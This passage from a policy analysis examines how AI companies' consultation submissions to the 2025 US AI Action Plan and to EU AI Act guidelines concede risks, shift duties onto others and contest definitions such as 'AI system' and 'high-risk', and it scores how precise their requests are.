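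For example, business gave "clear liability and safety rules" its highest score for any requirement. Yet CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission in the same consultation that strict liability, under which a seller pays for damage even without fault, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". A high score on that item therefore does not show who a respondent thinks should pay. The ratings show that business named harms and accepted rules in principle, but one has to read what firms wrote to learn which rules they would accept for themselves.

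### Worldviews in the 2025 US submissions

In 2025 the White House did not give firms a list of harms to rate, and they chose their own subjects. Carvão and colleagues found that industry largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic as the notable exception. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards a worldview the researchers call Accelerationist, which favours speed and deregulation. Older suppliers of business technology, such as Microsoft and IBM, leaned towards Responsible AI, which stresses trust, documentation and transparency. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and one, True Ventures, called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups".

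Carvão and colleagues also place Intel among the Safety Advocates because it asked for security features built into hardware. Intel sells processors with such features. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, warned that AI was giving unskilled attackers the abilities of a hostile state. Both warnings may be accurate, but a firm concedes nothing by naming a risk that its own products address.

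Under the three-step test, the Accelerationists and the Responsible AI firms are closer together than their labels suggest. IBM named high-risk uses as a problem but recommended voluntary impact assessments for them instead of mandatory external audits. Microsoft supported risk-based, sector-by-sector regulation within existing law. Neither asked for a new duty on companies that build models. Even Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm strongly opposed to rules for developers, accepted rules for people who misuse AI, wanting the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors".

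### What six firms conceded

The next table applies the test to six companies. For Meta, Microsoft and IBM, it relies on passages that Carvão and colleagues quote or summarise, so a blank for any of them is weaker evidence than a blank based on a full submission.

| Firm | Harms named | Rules or measures accepted | Would they bind the firm? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with biological weapons, including from its own model; cyberattacks; theft of models; economic disruption | Compulsory testing if evidence shows critical national security risks; stricter export controls | Yes, on that condition | Anthropic (2025) |
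| OpenAI | Cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks that advanced models worsen; Chinese espionage and Chinese models | Voluntary partnership with government; export controls; security requirements for data centres abroad | Not for its models; possibly for data centres abroad | OpenAI |
| Google | Misuse by bad actors; dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models | Voluntary evaluations; rules for specific applications; duties divided by role | Partly: documentation for deployers, if a law covers high-risk systems | Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) |
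| Meta | Loss of US leadership to China | None for models; opposes export controls on open models | No | Carvão and colleagues |
| Microsoft | Threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia; loss of public trust | Sector rules within existing law; voluntary standards | No new duty | Carvão and colleagues |
| IBM | Uses that put people's wellbeing at most risk; bias and security flaws in models | Controls on those uses; separate obligations for developers and deployers | Partly, depending on its role | Carvão and colleagues |

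Only Anthropic accepted a requirement to test its own models for dangers. It wanted the requirement to apply only if there was evidence of critical risk, and only after the government had built the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. Anthropic already ran such tests, so a requirement would have burdened it less than a rival that did not. Its concession was unusual because it offered evidence against its own product, telling officials that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development.

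OpenAI named several of the same dangers but drew the opposite conclusion about rules. It proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and get protection from liability in return, including exemption from state laws on the security of advanced models. Its example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that Congress would have to pass a law to override the states. Elsewhere OpenAI wrote that developers and users should follow common-sense technical standards and be accountable when they don't, but its detailed proposal contains no binding rule for models.

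### Risks that others must manage

When firms concede a risk, they mostly assign the work of managing it to somebody else. Google wrote that if governments do regulate high-risk systems, responsibility for each stage should fall on whoever has most control over it. It argued that a model's developer often cannot see how a deployer uses it, and that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Just Security, an online law and policy journal, called this "role-based" accountability in its roundup of the submissions. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* put it more bluntly, saying that Google would not want to be liable if somebody used a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen.

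The submissions discuss foreign rivals just as much. OpenAI warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain identity fraud. Anthropic asked for controls on the H20, a chip that an American company had designed for sale to China, and for fewer advanced chips to reach middle-ranking countries without review. Both measures would mainly burden chip sellers and foreign buyers. Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Anthropic does not publish its own weights, but Meta does, and Meta told the same officials that such controls would only weaken US interests.

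An innocent explanation for putting duties on deployers is that they know more about how a system is used. A hospital that installs a triage tool knows its patients, its staffing and how often nurses override the software. The company that trained the underlying model may know none of this, and a rule requiring it to monitor every ward would probably fail. Officials could adopt this division of duties on its merits, whoever proposed it. IBM also asked for separate obligations, though it sells to many of the businesses that would be deployers and so had some reason not to shift too much onto them.

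The same argument should place duties on developers for what they know best. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before any customer has it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google, which would itself be a deployer where it offers Gemini directly to the public, accepted the general principle and agreed that developers should give deployers documentation on matters such as training and human oversight. But it wanted evaluations for major risks to be voluntary, and asked that governments generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. Superior knowledge explains why Google wanted hospitals and banks to monitor their own systems, but not why Google's own tests should be optional, or why its position on misuse makes no exception for misuse that a developer could have foreseen.

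Firms tend strongly to assign risks to others, especially where liability is at stake, but some concessions concern their own products. Anthropic's remark about its own model is the clearest example. OpenAI also conceded that advanced models in general "exacerbated" some security risks.

### National security before bias, copyright and jobs

The large developers also conceded security risks more readily than everyday harms. Carvão and colleagues found that industry respondents rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination or equity. Anthropic's submission contains nothing on bias or copyright. The risks that firms did concede were still near-term ones. Anthropic expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and it had already measured progress on tasks related to weapons.

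Companies may concede security risks because doing so can help them. OpenAI asked for easier routes to government contracts, classified threat intelligence and faster security clearances. Microsoft pointed to its cloud services for classified work. Admitting that training on copyrighted books harms authors would bring no such benefit, and claimants could use the admission in court. OpenAI's submission refers to "ongoing litigation" over copyright.

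The developers did not concede that training on copyrighted work harms rights holders. OpenAI argued that training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and that its models do not erode the commercial value of the works they learn from. Google wrote that training on publicly available copyrighted material does not significantly affect rights holders. According to Platformer, Meta wanted the president to declare such training fair use by executive order. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, did raise the harm in its submission, complaining of training without permission.

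A company may also stay silent on an issue because an association it belongs to covers it. AI Progress (2025), a coalition that lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members, stressed the "essential role" of existing copyright law in its own response. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, covered the most serious risks to national security and public safety. Someone who read only Anthropic's submission would not learn that it belongs to a coalition with a position on copyright.

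The firms said more about jobs, but did not accept rules. Google foresaw "important shifts in the future of work" and recommended training. OpenAI wanted tax-favoured savings plans to cover courses for electricians and other workers in the AI supply chain. Anthropic went furthest, predicting that large-scale economic effects would become more visible in 2025. It asked the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys, and agencies to study how AI might change the tax base. These requests would create new work for government statisticians but not for employers or AI companies.

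Respondents occasionally mentioned bias, usually to support something they already wanted. IBM, which supports openly available models, argued that they make it more likely that outsiders will find and fix bias. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted access to government data partly because it could make models less biased. PepsiCo, a company outside the technology industry, was an exception. It wrote directly about employees, saying that companies must deploy automation responsibly and with the aim of improving workers' autonomy.

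The strongest counterexample is the 2020 EU consultation, in which business rated discrimination and fundamental rights above safety. The EU questionnaire listed those harms, whereas the White House asked in 2025 for ideas for sustaining American dominance in AI, and firms wrote for that audience. IBM (2025) opened its submission by quoting the administration's hope that the US would "solidify its position as the leader in AI", and OpenAI opened with a quotation from the president's executive order. The request therefore explains part of the emphasis on security in 2025.

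The request explains only part of this, because respondents were free to raise other subjects. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, used the same request to raise privacy and discrimination, according to Just Security. The two consultations also drew on different groups of firms. Only about a quarter of the 201 business respondents in the EU sample worked in technology, and many of the others were probably buyers of AI, who have their own reasons to worry about a discriminatory product. The preference for security risks is well supported for the big American developers in 2025, but the evidence does not establish it for business in general.

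### Signs of movement since the 2025 submissions

In March 2025, Anthropic wanted the administration to "encourage" AI companies to share more about how they develop and test models. After the government published its plan, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called standards for transparency in AI development a crucial next step. A common standard would constrain Anthropic more than encouragement would, but how much more depends on whether the law enforces it.

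Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* acknowledges a wider range of concerns than the company's 2025 submission, in which Google complained that policymakers paid too much attention to risk. The paper is undated but appears to be the later of the two, because it refers to recent advances in cybersecurity and biology, which it says call for safeguards on the most advanced models. It also mentions concerns about the future of work, the reliability of information, energy infrastructure and consumers' wellbeing, and raises the question of whether governments should oversee AI's development, availability and uses. Naming these concerns meets the first step of the test, but raising the question of oversight is not the same as accepting a rule.

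Neither paper answers a consultation, and a company that publishes its own paper chooses the subject and the timing. The papers are therefore weaker evidence of change than two answers from the same firm to similar official questions. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the government's AI Safety Institute, requested comments on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The responses offer one possible comparison, and can show whether developers now accept duties for the agents they build. Because the request covers only security, a firm's silence on bias, copyright or jobs would mean very little.

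## Identifying the definitions that firms contest

A firm that acknowledges a risk can still avoid the resulting rule if its product falls outside the rule's definitions. The AI Act's duties on AI systems apply only to software that meets the Act's definition of the term, and the heaviest of those duties apply only to systems that also count as "high-risk". Changing one word in either definition can therefore exempt a product from every duty that depends on that definition.

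Most companies have little to gain from such a change. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) note that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The companies with the most at stake make or use software for the sensitive purposes on the high-risk list, such as lending.

### A bank's credit scorecard

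A scorecard turns facts about a loan applicant into an estimated chance of default. Logistic regression software builds one from thousands of past loans, each labelled as repaid or not, by finding the weights that best fit those outcomes. The estimate for a new applicant is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a starting value plus each fact multiplied by its weight. Suppose z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debt ÷ yearly income). Someone who owes half a year's income and has never missed a payment has a z of −2 and an estimated 12% chance of default. One missed payment raises the estimate to 23%.

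If this scorecard is a high-risk AI system, its provider must meet standards for data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, run a quality management system, and put the scorecard through a conformity assessment before release. The Commission summarised these duties in a questionnaire that AFME, a banking association, completed (*Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, 2025). If the scorecard is not an AI system, none of these duties applies, although banking and data-protection law still do.

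A bank can argue that its scorecard is ordinary software, because once the weights are fixed it only multiplies and adds, and it gives the same applicant the same answer every time. The counterargument is that a computer, not a person, derived those weights from old loans, and they can carry forward any unfairness in that lending. The outcome depends on whether the legal definition is based on how a system is built or how it behaves in use.

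### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system by how it was built, as software developed with a technique listed in an annex. The list included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and "statistical approaches", so the definition plainly covered a regression scorecard. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

In their feedback on the proposal, technology companies and trade associations commonly objected that the list would cover ordinary software. Many asked for a narrower definition or for the OECD's 2019 definition. These requests differ, because the OECD definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which describes a bank's scorecard well. Adopting it would spare a multinational from working with several definitions, but would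 not by itself exempt the bank.

The Council dropped the statistical category in its 2022 position, and Parliament adopted wording close to the OECD's in 2023. The OECD revised its definition later that year, and the final Act follows the revision closely. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people.

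*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, counts a system as AI only if it infers *how* to decide. This excludes a compiler, which translates a programmer's code for a computer, even though compilers are complicated. It also excludes a system that decides asylum cases by applying rules that people wrote. By the same reasoning, two scorecards that do identical arithmetic can be classified differently if a computer found the weights in one and a committee chose them in the other. The table gives the most natural reading of each wording, and no court has ruled on any of them.

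| Wording | What decides | Weights learned from past loans | Weights chosen by a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Use of a listed technique, including statistics | AI system | Unclear; perhaps a knowledge-based method |
| OECD definition, 2019 | Predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set objectives | AI system | Probably an AI system |
| Council position, 2022 | Inference by machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods | Probably an AI system | Not an AI system |
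| Final Act, 2024 | Inferring how to generate outputs | Probably an AI system | Not an AI system |
| Some respondents' preference, late 2024 | Learning or adapting after release | Not an AI system if the weights stay fixed | Not an AI system |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Inference beyond "basic data processing" | Disputed | Probably not an AI system |

### What respondents asked for in late 2024

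The definition was already law by late 2024, so respondents could influence only its interpretation. The Commission told them that inference was a key distinguishing characteristic, and that autonomy and adaptiveness were "not decisive". It acknowledged doubt about both logistic regression and systems that stay static after release, and the bank's scorecard is an example of both.

CEPS analysed the answers to all 88 questions. On the ten-point scale of need for clarification, 142 respondents gave "infers" a 10 and 111 gave "adaptiveness" a 10. For "autonomy", 205 respondents, more than 61% of those who rated it, chose 8 or above. Another term, "machine-based", got the lowest score from 125 respondents. CEPS reports these ratings for all respondents together, so they don't show whether industry wanted more clarification than other respondents.

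In their written answers, many respondents feared that the definition would cover traditional software such as tax calculators, spreadsheet macros, decision trees and logistic regression. They argued that such tools don't learn after release. Several others worried that developers would relabel AI systems as traditional software to avoid the law. CEPS recommended a complexity threshold and a list of examples, but suggested considering a system's effects on society as well as its technical features. A simple scorecard might fall below a complexity threshold even though lenders can use it to decide who gets a mortgage.

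FEDMA's *Response to the consultation*, from the European data and marketing industry, asked the Commission to clarify that autonomy, adaptiveness and inference involve "learning from data or adjusting behavior dynamically" after deployment. The phrase leaves unclear whether learning before release is enough. If it is, a scorecard that learned from data only before release still counts as an AI system, but if the learning has to continue in use, it doesn't.

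ACT, an association of small app developers, rated all seven parts of the definition 10 in its *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024). It complained that the Act's scope "omits little to no software" and wanted to replace words such as "may", "infers" and "can" with "is intended to" or "intentionally does". ACT reasonably wants small developers to be able to tell whether the law applies to them. But the Act uses "infers" to distinguish AI from other software, and guidelines cannot replace that word.

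### What the February 2025 guidelines granted

The Commission published its guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

| Request | Outcome in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Exclude logistic regression | Partly met: regression appears among the exclusions, but how far the exclusion reaches is disputed |
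| Require learning after release | Refused: adaptiveness is optional |
| Exclude software that follows fixed human rules | Mostly met: database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and classic chess programs are out, but expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge are in |
| Publish a list of excluded software | Partly met: many examples, but no exhaustive list |
| Replace "may", "infers" and "can" with words about intention | Refused |
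| Prevent developers from relabelling AI as traditional software | Largely unmet: officials must assess each system individually, with no specific test for relabelling |

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression from the definition, as banks in particular had requested. The French Banking Federation and Alior Bank were among the respondents that CEPS names. But the Commission had itself raised regression before anyone answered the consultation, so the banks' answers did not necessarily cause the exclusion.

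The passage may also help banks less than it seems to. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". One of its examples is a weather simulation that uses machine learning to save computing time. A scorecard estimates whether a person will repay, rather than speeding up a calculation that someone would otherwise do more slowly.

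The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) used this point in its reply, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), to argue that regression remains covered when it informs decisions about people. Another part of the guidelines supports ICCL, because the European Commission describes supervised learning as learning from labelled examples and counts fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI. A scorecard is trained on labelled loans in the same way. The Dutch government had also wanted to keep rules with regression weights inside the definition.

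A bank could reply that the Commission says "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that the nearest models in the text are the regression methods. Another paragraph excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can match. Its examples are trivial, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but the principle is broad enough for a bank to invoke.

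ICCL's criticism of the Commission's reasons is harder to answer. The guidelines treat many years of use as one sign that a system is only basic data processing, but how long a scorecard has been used does not show whether it treats applicants fairly. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm commentary, welcomed the suggestion that regression could be out of scope but found no obvious logic behind the examples as a whole. This weakly reasoned concession to industry is only modest evidence of regulatory capture, because the Commission refused the more valuable request. That request, to count a system as AI only if it learns after release, would have exempted many advanced models as well as the scorecard.

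### Which systems are "high-risk"

A bank that cannot exclude its scorecard from the first definition must then deal with the second, that of a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect fraud, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, interprets this and the other categories. According to William Fry, an Irish law firm, the draft treats scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk whether the lender or an outside supplier runs them, but not systems used solely for pricing.

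Article 6(3) offers a way out for some listed uses. The 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so any system on its list was high-risk. Under the final Act, the provider can declare that its system is not high-risk if the system does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
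- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Software that sorts applicants' payslips into folders could qualify for the exemption. The scorecard almost certainly could not, because the exemption is unavailable to any system that profiles people, and estimating a person's chance of default from personal data is profiling. Asking a loan officer to approve each decision would not help either. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that under the draft, human intervention does not by itself take a system out of Annex III. Banks care so much about the definition of "AI system" because a scorecard that decides who gets a loan has few other ways to avoid Annex III once it meets that definition.

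The draft also limits how far a company can avoid the rules by dividing a product. According to Freshfields, only genuinely separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose, may stay outside the rules. The same approach covers AI agents that work together. The payslip sorter would lose its exemption if it also sent the scorecard a judgement about the applicant's reliability.

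Makers of physical products contest a different term, "safety component". The Act defines it as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. In its 2025 questionnaire, the Commission asked respondents which of eight kinds of component fit this definition, from a part that stops a machine when it behaves abnormally to one that only improves efficiency. A manufacturer that leaves the efficiency part unticked is asking for a narrower definition, even if it adds no written comment.

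### General-purpose AI in the 2026 draft

The sharpest disagreement over the draft concerns general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots that a customer could use to write a poem or make a hiring decision. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft, if those materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended and the system is high-risk. Banning these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote them. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of what the customer does.

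DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers market their systems for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. On the firm's reading, these providers may not be able to avoid the high-risk label by adding an exclusion to their terms.

The consultation on the EU's draft high-risk guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. Business groups complained that the draft left legal uncertainty and risked classifying too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk, according to Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

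The objection has some basis in the Act, which defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that falls outside a system's intended purpose but that the provider could have foreseen. The draft blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse by classifying a broadly marketed system as high-risk "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that sells a writing assistant and never mentions recruitment could find that recruitment is treated as an intended purpose.

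But the draft's point about disclaimers is strong. Without it, a company could advertise a chatbot to personnel departments and rely on a sentence in its terms to avoid the legal risk. Providers can still stay out of the high-risk category by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, but they can't sell for those uses while denying that they intend them. A general complaint about "legal uncertainty" should therefore be checked against the company's own advertising.

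### Who is the provider

Most of the Act's heavy duties fall on the provider. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a paper on testing language models against the Act, reproduces the definitions. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. A bank that builds a scorecard for its own lending is therefore both, while a bank that buys one is normally only a deployer.

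Under Article 25, a deployer can take on a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank could become a provider in the third way by using a general chatbot to rank loan applicants. Under the 2026 draft, however, the chatbot may already be high-risk because of how its maker marketed it, and the maker would then have a provider's duties too. The dispute over general-purpose AI is therefore partly about who does the compliance work. Google raised the same issue in 2025 when it asked US officials not to make developers responsible for customers' misuse.

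Respondents to the 2024 consultation asked who would be accountable if somebody used a general scraping tool to build a banned database of faces, and how responsibility moves along the supply chain. Both the tool's developer and its user could fairly ask this. ACT went further and asked the EU to limit the Act to risks that a company has actual knowledge of and can address. Under such a rule, a developer that did not test its product could have fewer duties than one that did. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so the division of responsibility is still unsettled.

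### "Significant harm" and "emotion recognition"

Firms also have reason to contest the definitions in the Act's bans, because a banned product cannot be sold at all. The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. When CEPS counted which parts respondents wanted clarified, 204 chose the techniques, 193 chose "significant harm" and 77 chose the words about placing a system on the market or using it.

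Respondents asked whether financial and psychological harm counts, and how to treat small harms that accumulate. Some stressed that a minor harm can be significant for a vulnerable person, a reading that would widen the ban. FEDMA wanted a narrower ban with "a very high threshold", under which the harm must have a very significant impact and must either have occurred already or be very likely. It also wanted every ban to require intent or gross negligence.

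FEDMA based part of its case on recital 29, which protects lawful advertising. But under the same recital, the ban can apply even if a company doesn't intend significant harm, and the article covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to. Requiring intent would therefore change the law. FEDMA's wish for a clear line between persuasion and manipulation is different, because the Act leaves that line open and advertisers need to know where it is.

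Emotion recognition is banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and is high-risk elsewhere. In the CEPS data, 155 respondents wanted clarification of what it means to identify or infer emotions, 154 asked which workplaces and schools the ban covers, and 143 asked about the exceptions. Some wanted to protect particular products, including systems that detect tired drivers and customer-service chatbots that adapt to a user's mood. Others feared that employers would use the safety exception to justify constant monitoring, and wanted the exception narrowed.

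The Commission adopted industry's narrower reading of the technology in its separate guidelines on banned practices, also published in February 2025. It limited the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the ban does not cover software that detects anger in a typed message. It also left out call centres that track their customers' emotions. But it sided with critics by extending "workplace" to job applicants and by refusing to let the safety exception cover general monitoring of stress.

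### Requests for wider terms

The 2025 consultation on high-risk systems included a question on whether the lists should change and drew 547 responses, 243 of them from companies and associations. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans and around 20% proposed additions or extensions to the high-risk list. Most did not support removing anything. The report counts respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the lists, so it overstates active support for them.

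Respondents wanted the emotion recognition ban to cover migration, and the high-risk list to cover tenant screening, debt collection and more kinds of insurance. The Commission made no immediate changes. It left some questions for the forthcoming guidelines and marked others for monitoring, citing a lack of evidence of harm. Respondents also raised AI that generates nude images, one subject of the ban that the 2026 Omnibus later added.

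Unlike the groups asking for additions, most governments represented in the Commission's discussions saw no need to change either list before the rules had been tested. Some still pointed to gaps, including therapy chatbots that are not medical devices and software that helps decide who may hold a firearms licence.

Adding to the lists of banned and high-risk AI uses is procedurally harder than narrowing how they are read. A new ban needs legislation, and to add a high-risk use the Commission must formally amend the list after finding that the use falls in one of eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Non-binding guidelines can narrow the reading of a list. So a firm that wants less regulation has good reason to call its request a clarification, while an NGO that wants more regulation often has to ask openly for an amendment. Guidelines can also widen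 the rules' scope, as the draft on general-purpose AI does, but the difference in procedure helps explain why industry answers contain so many requests for clarity.

### When a request for clarity is a request for exemption

A respondent that asks for a clearer definition may want certainty or an exemption. One way to tell is to consider how it would react to a clear answer that went against it. If the Commission declared that every regression scorecard is an AI system, a bank that wanted only certainty could start to comply, so an objection would suggest that it had been asking for an exemption. Some respondents already reveal that they want an exemption by specifying the only clarification they would accept. FEDMA, for example, asks that AI-based marketing segmentation and personnel management be "clearly excluded" from the ban on social scoring.

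Comparing a request with the legal text shows whether a respondent wants officials to confirm an existing exemption or create a new one. The two can be hard to tell apart, as with fraud detection. The high-risk list exempts it from the credit-scoring category, and under a recital, the separate ban on predicting crime does not cover fraud analytics that do not profile individuals. FEDMA asked for "AI based profiling" to prevent fraud to be excluded from that ban, which sounds like a request for confirmation but goes further than the recital.

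It also helps to list which of the respondent's products would fall outside the law under its preferred wording, and to check whether the reason it gives would apply to a rival's product. ACT's proposed exclusions, such as memory and file management, are easy to defend because they would benefit almost every developer equally and cover functions that nobody regards as AI. Asking for an exemption is not improper, and refusing every request would have brought ordinary software such as spreadsheets under the law.

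Researchers also ask for clarity in consultations, so their submissions are a useful comparison with those of companies. In *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025), who had no product in the high-risk category for education, identified undefined terms in it, contradictions within the Act and problems in how the Act interacts with data-protection law. If a company and a disinterested academic both call a term unclear, it probably is, and the meaning the company proposes shows its strategy.

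More of these comparisons are now possible. In April 2025, Lanamäki asked the Commission for the answers that industry organisations and academics had sent to the late 2024 consultation, and received them (*Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, 2025). An analyst could take each term that both groups wanted clarified, record the definition each group proposed, and count how often the industry definition excludes the respondent's own products.

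## Judging where a submission is precise and where it is vague

Officials can copy a proposed sentence into a draft, but a call for "balance" leaves the drafting to them. A precise request is also some evidence that the company cares about the matter, because somebody had to find the provision, decide what was wrong with it and agree on a change. Critics often say that firms are exact about the exemptions they want and vague about the obligations they accept. Checking that claim requires a way to score how precise each request is.

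### A four-level scale

| Level | What the request contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General principle | A value or aim, without an action | OpenAI: any controls on model weights "should strike a balance" |
| 2. Named topic | A subject and a direction | Anthropic: faster security clearances for people in the industry |
| 3. Named provision with a stated change | An existing law, rule or programme, and what should change in it | OpenAI: remove the country caps on computing power from the export rules |
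| 4. Replacement wording | The words the respondent wants to see | ACT: put "is intended to" in place of words such as "may" in the EU definition of AI |

A request to keep a provision unchanged also belongs at level 3. Cuéllar (2004) treated such requests the same way in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, an article on public participation in US rulemaking. A request to speed up a process belongs at level 2 unless the firm says which step should change.

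### Eighty-four requests, line by line

The next table applies the scale to OpenAI's and Anthropic's full answers to the 2025 US request for information. Each bullet point or headed proposal counts as one request, as does any request in the running text that no bullet repeats. A request reduces the firm's duties if any part of it would remove, relax or speed up a requirement or restriction that the firm faces. It adds to them if it would create a requirement or restriction that the firm might have to meet, even conditionally. Other requests, such as funding for power lines or controls on Chinese buyers, do neither.

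| Firm and effect on its own duties | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reduce | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| OpenAI: add | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI: neither | 4 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 26 |
| **OpenAI: all** | **5** | **32** | **10** | **0** | **47** |
| Anthropic: reduce | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Anthropic: add | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic: neither | 0 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 27 |
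| **Anthropic: all** | **0** | **30** | **7** | **0** | **37** |

OpenAI fits the criticism that companies are precise about the relief they want and vague about the duties they would accept. Half of its requests for relief name a provision and the change it wants, but none of the requests that would add to its duties do. Its most exact passage concerns FedRAMP, the security approval that cloud services need before federal agencies can use them. OpenAI wrote that approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the commercial market. It listed six possible criteria for a faster route, including a model ranked in the top 20 of a recognised evaluation and a recent penetration test by an outside firm with every finding addressed. Its proposal that AI companies give computing power to public universities describes the quantity only as "meaningful amounts".

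Anthropic's submission doesn't fit this pattern. Its seven requests for relief, which concern permits, procurement and clearances, are all at level 2. Three requests that would add to its duties are also at level 2: compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks, export restrictions on "certain model weights", and security requirements for suppliers of AI to the government. Its request that the administration encourage disclosure does not count as a duty. Anthropic was most exact about other people's obligations and the government's own work. Of its seven level 3 requests, three concern chip exports, three concern questions in Census Bureau surveys, and one is for the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute.

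The result for OpenAI depends heavily on one coding decision. Five of the seven requests that would add to its obligations are security conditions for data centres and chips abroad, and some are quite detailed, such as a ban on Huawei's Ascend chips. They are at level 2 because OpenAI did not say where in the export rules they would go. But it sorted them by the country tiers of the January 2025 "diffusion rule", which governs exports of advanced AI chips. If a coder counted the tiers as naming the provision, all five would move to level 3, and OpenAI would look more precise about obligations than about relief. The counts also come from a single reading that no second coder checked.

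Under either coding, neither firm proposed an exact duty covering its own models. OpenAI offered only a general principle of accountability. Anthropic gave a condition for compulsory testing but did not say which models the rule would cover, which tests would satisfy it or who would enforce it. However, a footnote cites Anthropic's earlier essay on regulation, so an analyst should follow such references before calling a request vague.

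It is also easier for a request for an exemption to score well on the scale than for a proposed duty. A firm that wants relief can name the rule that burdens it, but a firm proposing a new duty has no existing provision to cite. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) noted that the president had already revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI, so a company proposing a federal duty for model developers had little text to amend.

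A scale based on detail instead of provisions gives different results. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, scores policy statements from 0 for pure aspiration to 3 for several concrete parameters, with a 2 for a single number, threshold or defined condition. Anthropic's testing duty would score at least 2 because it has a condition, and so would the company's target of 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Both are at level 2 on the four-level provision scale, which gives no credit for the number. OpenAI's "meaningful amounts" of computing power would probably score 1 on the *Agora* scale. Using both scales takes little extra time and shows whether a finding depends on the choice of scale.

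### When there is a draft to correct

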